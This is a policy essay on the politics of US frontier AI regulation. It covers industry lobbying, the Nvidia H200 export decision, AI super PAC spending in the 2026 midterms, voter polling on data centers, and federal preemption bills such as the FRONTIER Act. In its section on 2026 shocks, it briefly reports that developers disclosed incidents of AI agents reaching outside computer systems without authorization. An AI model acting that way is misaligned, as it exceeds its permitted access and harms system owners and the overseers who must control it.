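However, a good safety law would also make a careless company catch up with a careful one. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this would be capture only if the public ended up worse off. Anthropic's motives may be partly commercial, which is a reason to check its claims but not to conclude that the rule is bad.

The theory that AI companies support regulation to hinder rivals fits export controls better than it fits the state laws. Anthropic has publicly supported strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. These limits hold back Chinese developers that compete with it, and no revenue threshold exempts them. Because the controls serve both Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated concern about security, its support for them doesn't show which matters more to it.

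The evidence that companies block rules is broader than the evidence that they use them against competitors. Most changes to SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they were finalized made them less demanding, and far more organizations registered opposition to SB 1047 than to any milder bill. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees also feared weak regulation or none, while only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. But this account fits Meta and the trade associations better than frontier developers as a group. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic supported California's laws on auditing.

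A high revenue threshold gives a bill's drafter a good answer to the charge that the bill protects large companies from small ones. But it also exempts any small company with a dangerous model, which makes the bill easier to attack as too weak.

### Nvidia and the H200

Nvidia's lobbying on chip exports is the clearest recent case of access to the executive branch. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that Huang had built a close relationship with the president.

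The administration gave other reasons. When Trump announced the decision, he said that sales would go only to approved customers, under conditions that protected national security, and that the government would receive 25% of the proceeds. He said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were excluded. Officials who favored such sales also argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that it was better to keep them dependent on American technology.

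These could be the real reasons. Trump was also trying to improve trade relations with China, and he liked deals in which the government took a share. Huang may have persuaded him, supplied arguments for something he already wanted to do, or made little difference, and the order of events is consistent with all three.

Still, the case for influence is stronger here than for most legislation. Nvidia won a change in policy, which Baumgartner and colleagues found hard to do. The decision depended largely on the president, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had direct access to him. A chief executive who meets the president occasionally doesn't have to register as a lobbyist. Nvidia's reported lobbying spending in 2025 was less than a quarter of Meta's, so ranking companies by spending would have understated Nvidia's importance.

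Lobbying does not guarantee favorable treatment from the executive branch. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than Nvidia reported, yet in June the government halted the launch of the company's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS.

Nvidia has also gained less from its victory than first appeared. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. In November the department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers.

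Whether the H200 decision was capture depends on whether it harmed the public, and people who study export controls disagree about that. Those who think it did harm the public can try to change who makes such decisions. A revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which lawmakers want to attach to the annual defense bill, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A statutory ban would make private access to a president less valuable, because a president could not lift it alone. It would also be hard to reverse if it proved to be a mistake, and Congress, which Nvidia can also lobby, would first have to pass it.

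## Elections, campaign money and public opinion

Lobbyists have to persuade whoever holds office, but campaign donors can influence who that is by helping friendly candidates win and hostile ones lose. Voters can reward or punish the same candidates for their own reasons. Legislators try to anticipate what donors and voters will do, so an election can change a bill long before polling day, even if the donors never spend the money.

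Suppose a state legislator who hopes to run for Congress is deciding whether to sponsor a strict AI bill:

Change in her chance of winning = v − q × h

Here v is what she gains from voters who like the bill, q is the probability that a hostile group spends against her, and h is the damage if it does. If q is 10% and h is 10 percentage points, the expected damage is one point, so she should sponsor the bill if it would gain her two points with voters but drop it if it would gain her only half a point. The 2026 elections provide some evidence about the damage donors can do and the reward voters offer.

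### The two networks

Most of the money that groups spent specifically on AI came through two networks of super PACs. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Two former congressmen founded it to oppose Leading the Future.

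Scripps News (2026) reports that Public First's advocacy arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. Even with that restriction, a donation that covers a group's other costs leaves more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

NDTV Profit reports the commonly quoted totals. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided at the time of the report. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

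Federal election filings account for only part of the networks' combined total of $117 million. Stan cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which puts all AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, about two-thirds of that total. The gap seems to be larger for Public First. Sledge found $50.7 million of primary spending by the two networks in the filings, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* attributes $27.4 million of primary spending to Leading the Future. That would leave about $23 million for Public First, which had spent only $1.1 million more on general-election races by October 26, according to HR NEWS (2026).

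The rest may have gone to issue advertising, state races or other committees, such as the one supporting Scott Wiener to which Public First gave $3 million. So Public First may have spent less than its rival on directly promoting and attacking candidates, although its announced total is higher.

Neither total includes other political spending by people and companies with a large stake in AI. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier developer, put more than $445 million into the election, though most of it was not about AI. Meta planned to give $65 million to two committees that work on state races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). States have passed all the American laws on frontier AI, so Meta's money may affect the next one more than any money spent on Congress.

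### What a win rate measures

Leading the Future won 85% of its races, but it chose mostly easy ones. It spent about $10 million in the general election, largely on safe seats. For example, if 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had even odds, it could expect about 43 winners even if its spending changed no votes.

White's *Election results* gives another reason to distrust win rates. Crypto and AI money together backed the winning side in primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. But only 72% of the dollars went to the winning side, so the success rate was lower in the expensive races, where the money had the most chance of making a difference.

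Donors may still want to help a candidate who is certain to win, because she may take their calls later. But the winner doesn't always agree with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California received nearly $600,000 in support and takes a position close to the group's, but he may have held it already, which would explain why the group chose him.

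### The contested races

Close races are more informative, though there were few of them and a national swing to the Democrats affected every one in November.

| Race | AI money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | About $8 million against Alex Bores; $13 million to $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
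| North Carolina's 1st and Montana's 1st Districts | Over $500,000 each for Laurie Buckhout (R) and Aaron Flint (R) | Both lost |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First backed Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel won |
| San Francisco House seat | $3 million from Public First to a committee backing Wiener (D) | Wiener won |

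Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first target. HR NEWS reports that he had 35% of the vote in the June primary to Micah Lasher's 39%, with 85% of ballots counted. Bores probably had no advantage in outside money. Public First spent more for him than Leading the Future spent against him, but a super PAC backed by former New York City mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million promoting Lasher, which brought the two opposing groups' total to about $18 million. Lasher also had endorsements from Governor Hochul and the retiring incumbent, so it is hard to tell from the result whether Leading the Future's spending was decisive.

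Even if the attacks defeated Bores, voters were not rejecting AI regulation. The Los Angeles Times describes ads and mailings that made him look like a hypocrite on immigration by citing his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities. Bores says he left because of that work. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry may have got a similar vote in Congress for its $8 million. But it did keep out a legislator with unusual expertise, and it showed other sponsors of AI bills that they might be attacked too.

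The victory also cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation, about three times what it had spent on the race. Brockman cancelled the donation after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Bores argues that the attacks raised the profile of AI as an issue, which may be true, though as the losing candidate he has a motive to think so.

In South Carolina, Graham lost a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", but the loss is weak evidence that AI money hurt her. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that much of the money arrived in the final weeks, when the seat already looked vulnerable. Donors who rush to help candidates in trouble will back a lot of losers even if their ads work. Republicans also lost nearly every statewide race in Texas, where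 Musk spent roughly $224 million to help them.

Rutinel's victory is better evidence about voters than Wiener's, because San Francisco is heavily Democratic, while both parties have won Colorado's 8th District narrowly. Rutinel had helped write the state's 2024 AI Act and, by Miller and colleagues' account, made his record on AI laws central to his campaign. Voters evidently didn't punish him much for the act, which Colorado had replaced six months earlier. It is unclear whether they rewarded him for it, since a Democrat with no record on AI might also have won the district that year.

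### Fairshake in 2024 and 2026

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist and some large donors with it. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and $40 million helping a Republican defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic who chaired the banking committee. Their ads rarely mentioned crypto. Leading the Future's ads similarly avoided AI, presenting one Texas candidate as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs.

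Fairshake's side won 52 (85%) of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000 in 2024, the same win rate as Leading the Future's in 2026. Yet commentators treated Fairshake as one of the most effective groups in Washington and Leading the Future as a disappointment. The difference was in the important races. Fairshake had beaten a powerful committee chairman in a general election, while Leading the Future lost its largest bet of that kind.

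Crypto was also easier to protect this way than AI. Few voters cared about crypto in 2024, and no large crypto company was funding the other side. By late 2026, AI had become controversial, and a leading AI developer was helping to fund the opposition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, a quarter more than before, and Miller and colleagues describe its results as poor. Brown, who campaigned against data centers, won back a Senate seat two years after losing his, which makes Fairshake's threat to end politicians' careers less frightening.

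### What voters were asked

Most claims that voters now care about AI rest on the NBC exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the poll's question about what influenced people's votes as one about data centers, while the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* says it covered both AI and data centers. Either way, the question doesn't isolate AI, and it lets a voter name several "major" factors. Pollsters who asked about priorities got a different impression, as reported in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) and Daniller, Cerda and colleagues' *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026).

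| Poll | Substance of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll, November | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | Two-thirds said more harm |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much did data centers (or AI and data centers) matter to your vote? | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| NBC exit poll, November | Would you oppose a new data center in your community? | 76% would |
| AP Voter Poll, November | What is the top issue facing the country? | Most said the economy or the state of democracy |
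| Pew, July | How concerned are you about AI's role in the economy? | 49% very concerned, against 56% for gas prices |
| Pew, July | Which party do you agree with on AI policy? | 51% said neither |

These results are compatible, because a voter might call data centers a major factor if she thinks they raise her electricity bill, but tell another pollster that the economy is her top issue. This makes it hard to say how many votes AI changed. In the AP poll, about four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition to Trump, and CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on him.

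*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) is the best attempt to connect data centers to votes. It reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centers in their communities. Opponents favored the local Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey can't show whether people opposed data centers before they chose a candidate. Those who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted their candidate's view, especially once Trump was praising data centers.

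### From data centers to safety rules

Voters also passed 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centers, including an outright ban in Ohio. It is unclear whether this anger would help a law that requires frontier AI developers to test their models or report incidents.

The survey gives some reason for doubt. When the researchers asked people why they opposed data centers, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. One of these respondents, however, wanted AI proven safe before any large-scale deployment, which is close to what advocates of mandatory testing want.

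A politician can satisfy most of these voters without regulating AI models. Texas governor Greg Abbott had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centers. He still lost to a Democrat who said the pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. Abbott's reversal is good evidence that politicians respond to voters on AI infrastructure, but neither the pause nor the moratorium would have improved a developer's safety plan.

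CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to do more harm than good also tend to oppose data centers. Politicians may connect data centers with AI safety even if voters don't. A candidate who has won by attacking technology companies has already given up most of the industry's support, so she has less to lose by later voting for safety rules. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to accuse tech titans of building bunkers while warning that their own technology could cause human extinction.

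General support for safety rules is high, but it is easy to express. Brad Carson of Public First cites polls in which more than 80% of adults want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security. That question combines a rare danger with an everyday one, and respondents can say yes without giving up another priority. A better survey would show people pairs of invented candidates whose positions vary at random on data centers, jobs, model testing and ordinary issues such as taxes, and ask which they would vote for. If supporting model testing gained a candidate as many votes as opposing data centers did, frontier safety would have a constituency of its own. I would guess that supporting model testing gains far fewer votes.

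### Fear of being targeted

Campaign money may have its largest effect on bills that nobody introduces. If every legislator in the earlier example drops her bill, the hostile group spends nothing and its influence doesn't appear in the filings. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors tougher rules, told Bloomberg in early 2026 that members of both parties were "scared" of another Fairshake. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thinks Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of working on AI safety at all. Both oppose the industry's campaign, and neither names a bill that legislators abandoned out of fear.

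The timing of some events fits the theory. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025, and California's legislators weakened SB 53 on August 29 and September 5. But technology companies and the governor's office were already negotiating over the bill, and Wiener was not avoiding the issue. In Utah, Doug Fiefia withdrew his bill after pressure from the White House, which is a different kind of threat from super PAC spending. No legislator seems to have publicly admitted to softening a frontier bill because of a super PAC, though few would admit it.

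Some legislators weren't deterred. California passed two AI auditing laws in September 2026, less than three months after Bores lost. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported both, so the laws' sponsors had less to fear than the sponsor of a bill the whole industry opposed.

Researchers could look for signs that federal super PACs deter state AI legislation by comparing state legislators who later ran for Congress with similar colleagues who didn't. If the first group introduced fewer or weaker AI bills after August 2025 while the second group's bills didn't change, fear of the super PACs would be a plausible explanation.

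The November results probably made the threat less credible. According to the syndicated report NDTV Profit carried, Alex Jacquez of the progressive Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028. It also did better in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates can't rely on party loyalty. An ambitious Democrat in a safe seat may therefore still have reason to worry.

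### The 2025 claim that AI safety wins no votes

Kuperman wrote in *The case for an AI safety political party in the US* (2025) that concern about AI had produced no sustained political movement and that the groups shaping AI policy had generally avoided electoral politics. Leicht had argued that AI safety lacked both vocal public support and a place in a party's platform. In June 2025, he wrote in *Threading the Needle* that he saw growing political support for a platform on AI and jobs, but that no such platform existed yet.

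Kuperman's description is out of date, because advocates of AI safety rules now have a well-funded electoral network and two people who wrote major state AI laws are going to Congress. Leicht was right about 2025, but public support has since become much more vocal, at least on data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms.

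The claim is better supported for frontier safety specifically. Individual candidates ran on it, but neither party made it a central national promise, and in July half the public agreed with neither party on AI. No poll has shown that a position on frontier models changed many votes. Bores, the candidate most closely identified with the issue, lost a primary, but the winner also supported safety rules, so the result is weak evidence about the issue's appeal.

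The election may also have made AI more partisan, which Leicht feared. UA.News reports that several Republicans backed by Public First lost, while the Democrats it backed did better. The results reflect the national swing at least as much as anything about AI, but they leave safety advocates with fewer Republican allies in office. Advocates have better prospects with Republican voters, 52% of whom opposed data centers in their communities in the August survey. A Republican who wanted to regulate AI companies would therefore not necessarily be defying her own supporters.

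## Federal AI legislation in the United States

Since May 2025, supporters of federal preemption have made a series of proposals for Congress to override state AI laws. None has become law. The proposals differ in how much state law they would preempt and what they offer opponents in return, which makes them a useful test of whether redesigning a proposal can get it passed.

The technology industry makes most of the case for preemption. The chief economist of the trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The simpler argument is that companies want one set of rules. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December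 2026 that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most, according to Keith.

### Preemption with little in return

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could hope to pass this one without Democratic votes. The moratorium would have blocked nearly all state laws aimed specifically at AI without putting federal rules in their place.

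Senator Ted Cruz revised the moratorium on state AI laws for the Senate by tying it to federal broadband money. At the end of June he agreed on a further revision with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where state law protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that this condition could cancel the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

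The vote overstates the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Still, Republicans held 53 seats and evidently lacked the votes to keep it. The last redesign failed partly because of its wording, which mattered because Blackburn's vote was in doubt.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes how they circulated new language in November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. This would have made preemption harder for its opponents to vote against, but no more appealing to them. Congress passed the defense bill without the preemption language.

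President Trump then acted alone, through an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order created the Justice Department task force and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. California was an obvious target because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would leave in place state laws on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI.

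By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had objected to a parallel attempt by the Federal Communications Commission. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would displace conflicting state laws like Colorado's 2024 act. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether any court would rule on the theory before Congress wrote a statute. The order may have discouraged some states anyway, because fear of losing money can deter a legislature before any court rules.

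### The bargain of June 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill and eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Trahan wrote that she was motivated by the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. On June 4 the two released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. They argued that AI policy will last only if both parties write it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

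Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* sets out the exchange:

- For three years, states could not enforce laws specifically targeting the development of AI models. They would keep their general laws and their rules on how people use AI.
- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a safety framework and follow it.
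- Licensed auditors would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The draft's text requires this every six months.
- A violation could cost up to $1 million for each day it lasted.
- The federal standards center, CAISI, would license the auditors. The draft authorized $100 million a year for it for three years.

These duties were stricter than those in any state law. A violation lasting 30 days could have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. The Illinois auditors will not have to judge the quality of a framework. The Commerce Department could also have set a minimum quality for the published documents. Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, cites xAI to show why a minimum matters. The company complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework, and the state has no realistic way to make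 it write a better one.

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gave developers a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and its transparency duties expired three years after enactment. States would therefore have been preempted for three years in exchange for about two years of federal duties. If preemption began at enactment, states would also have lost their frontier AI laws up to a year before the federal duties applied. The draft only authorized the $100 million, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

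The common expiry date could have been useful, however. Each side would have needed the other's votes to renew the part it wanted.

### Who rejected it

Safety groups objected mainly to the preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling it a "generational mistake". His group began running ads against it in Trahan's home state that week. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote on June 16 to oppose the preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes further opposition from industry, civil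 society and labor groups.

House Democratic leaders were preparing their own AI agenda for the midterms, which gave them another reason to keep their distance. Their AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", though Bullock points out that no earlier federal bill had gone nearly as far on frontier safety.

Bullock himself objected to the drafting, which displaced laws "specifically regulating" AI development, a phrase that no existing preemption statute uses. He expects courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. Federal law bars states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and in *National Meat Association v. Harris* the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling certain meat in effect regulated slaughterhouse operations. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots that endanger children might count as regulating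 development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

He therefore thought the draft would displace the AI laws of Texas and Colorado as well as the three frontier laws, and possibly many child-safety laws. He predicted that most AI safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral if the sponsors limited preemption to the frontier laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the sponsors tried something close to this by introducing the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed within the broader June framework, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of the Act's preemption clause. The comparison below also uses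 the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State rules displaced | Any that specifically regulate AI development | New duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date |
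| Main duties start at | $500 million in annual revenue | Over three years, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending |
| Audits | Every six months, for compliance and adequacy | Annual, for compliance; the very largest developers also face continuous review of adequacy |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Power to suspend a model | No | Yes, by emergency order |

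The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders respond to a problem the June draft had not addressed. On June 12 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. Under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last at most 45 days, the developer could demand a hearing, and courts would review later orders. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way.

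Without changing state law, the bill would create a power to stop a dangerous model, which safety advocates want and none of the state laws provides. It would also protect developers from improvised orders. But it would take discretion away from the president, who could veto it.

Some critics of the June draft became more supportive. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, the advocate Nat Purser welcomed the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions but still wanted changes. These reactions are consistent with Bullock's prediction, though a sponsor's office naturally publishes the most favorable ones. The LessWrong post approved of the faster incident reports but criticized the sponsors for dropping the whistleblower protections. The bill also lets officials raise its coverage thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend it to a cheaply trained model that turned out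 to be dangerous.

The redesign won over some advocates, but the bill has not advanced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill has been in committee since the day they introduced it.

After the November election, Trahan changed the bargain again. Her November 19 outline would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal law. According to Lau and colleagues, she was also expanding incident reporting and adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

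A federal floor removes much of what the industry wanted from the deal, because companies would have to meet any stricter state requirements as well as the federal ones. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stricter. A state law that required incident reports within 24 hours but no audits would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act on reporting and weaker on audits. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, would have Congress match the strongest state protections, which would avoid most such disputes because states would have less reason to go further.

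Careful drafting can produce a deal only if the two sides' limits overlap. Suppose Republicans will accept new federal duties only if the law displaces at least 30% of state AI rules, and Democrats will let it displace at most 40%. Any share between 30% and 40% would satisfy both. If Democrats lower their limit to 20% because they have won an election, no share will work. Stronger federal duties might raise the Democrats' limit again, but Republicans would probably want more preemption in return.

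### Kingdon's policy windows

So far the sequence of events seems to favor the political explanation, but political scientists have long argued that timing can matter as much as the balance of interests or the text of a proposal. The best-known version of this argument is in John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people working on federal health and transportation policy in the late 1970s.

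Kingdon described three processes, or "streams", that run largely independently:

- Problems: officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, often because of a disaster or a change in a statistic.
- Policies: specialists propose, criticize and combine ideas for years, until a few survive as workable.
- Politics: elections, changes of administration and shifts in the national mood make some actions possible and others hopeless.

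A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to push their proposal. Major change is likely only if all three streams come together, and a policy entrepreneur usually has to connect them. Windows close quickly. People may lose interest, decide they have dealt with the problem, or discover that nobody has a proposal ready. The drug law of 1962 fits this account well, because thalidomide was the pressing problem and Kefauver both supplied the bill and connected the streams.

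The theory is easy to apply after the fact, because one can always infer from a law's passage that the streams met and from its failure that one was missing. Applying it usefully to 2026 requires evidence, other than the bill's failure, of which stream was missing.

### The shocks of 2026

Several events during the year could have created an opportunity for federal legislation. Mythos changed officials' views before anyone had been hurt. The White House had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, but in early June it ordered a voluntary program to test the hacking abilities of new models. Between July and September, leading developers disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had reached outside computer systems without authorization.

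One incident was disclosed in the same week as the FRONTIER Act. Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited it in the announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office as the kind of incident that companies shouldn't keep secret. The sponsors had been negotiating for months, so the incident can't explain most of the bill's contents, but it gave them a better argument for the bill.

The companies' position also shifted. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on September 9. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry slow down and let outside evaluators work inside its companies. At the end of the month an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into several AI developers, which Axios reports had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July incident.

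On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Congress passed no statute, and the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

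The accord may have helped close what Kingdon calls the policy window, because it let politicians say they had acted. But it could also make a later law easier to pass, because a company that already pays an external auditor has less to lose from a law that requires one. Voluntary safety frameworks may have had this effect in California.

The shocks appear to have changed the content of federal proposals more than their chances of passing. In 2025 the leading proposals only took power away from the states. By the summer of 2026 the leading bill included audits, large fines and a power to suspend models. Some of this might have happened anyway, since the 99–1 vote had shown that preemption alone would fail and Obernolte needed a Democrat. But Trahan says Mythos was a large part of why she joined him, and the sponsors probably would not have added emergency orders without the Fable episode.

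Lobbying explains less of this sequence of events. The industry wanted preemption throughout and spent record sums on lobbying, but Congress did not enact it. The industry did avoid binding federal duties, although by September some of the largest companies were asking for rules.

### No coalition, or no agreed design?

The political stream was arguably missing in 2026. The June draft's sponsors were fairly junior and, according to Bullock, neither appeared to have party leaders' support. Democrats expected to gain seats in November, so they had little reason to settle before then. The White House had not clearly supported any binding bill.

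The other reading is that Congress never had an agreed design. The sponsors fundamentally changed the preemption clause twice in under six months, first narrowing it and then converting it into a floor. Bullock also found that the June draft left unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored its auditor's recommendations. Kefauver had worked on drug regulation for almost three years when his opportunity came, whereas the FRONTIER Act was about three months old at the election. Congress rarely passes anything complicated that quickly, so its failure to pass the Act by then is weak evidence about the bill.

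The first reading is more convincing because the unsettled part of the design was mostly preemption. Preemption determines who gets to regulate, which is a question about power even when the argument is over the meaning of "specifically regulating". The sponsors took some of the June draft's transparency rules almost word for word from California's law, and Illinois had passed an audit requirement nearly unanimously. If enough members of Congress had wanted to regulate developers, they could have passed the transparency and audit rules and left state laws alone. Congress kept returning to preemption because Republicans wanted it in exchange for their votes.

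Still, the bill's wording affected who opposed it. Some safety advocates became more open to it when the clause became narrower, and their support could matter if the bill is only a few votes short.

### The Congress that sits from January 2027

The FRONTIER Act expires with the present Congress on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Congress will be more interested in AI, and more people will be competing to control the issue. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

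If politics decides the outcome, a bill with a federal floor may pass the House and then fail. Its supporters will need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Even a popular bill may fail. In September 2026 the House voted 417–3 for a mild bill asking state regulators to consider making data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, but Senate Democrats blocked it on a 57–43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). On this view, the most likely results are investigations, more executive action and no statute, unless another incident changes what Republican voters demand.

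People who emphasize design should expect that legislators are already willing to vote for better-worded bills. On this view, a bill that replaced the three frontier laws with stricter federal duties, and clearly left other state laws alone, would attract members of both parties. Less contested parts, such as permanent funding for CAISI, would pass separately or as part of the defense bill. If even those parts fail after sponsors have fixed the obvious drafting problems, this view will look much weaker.

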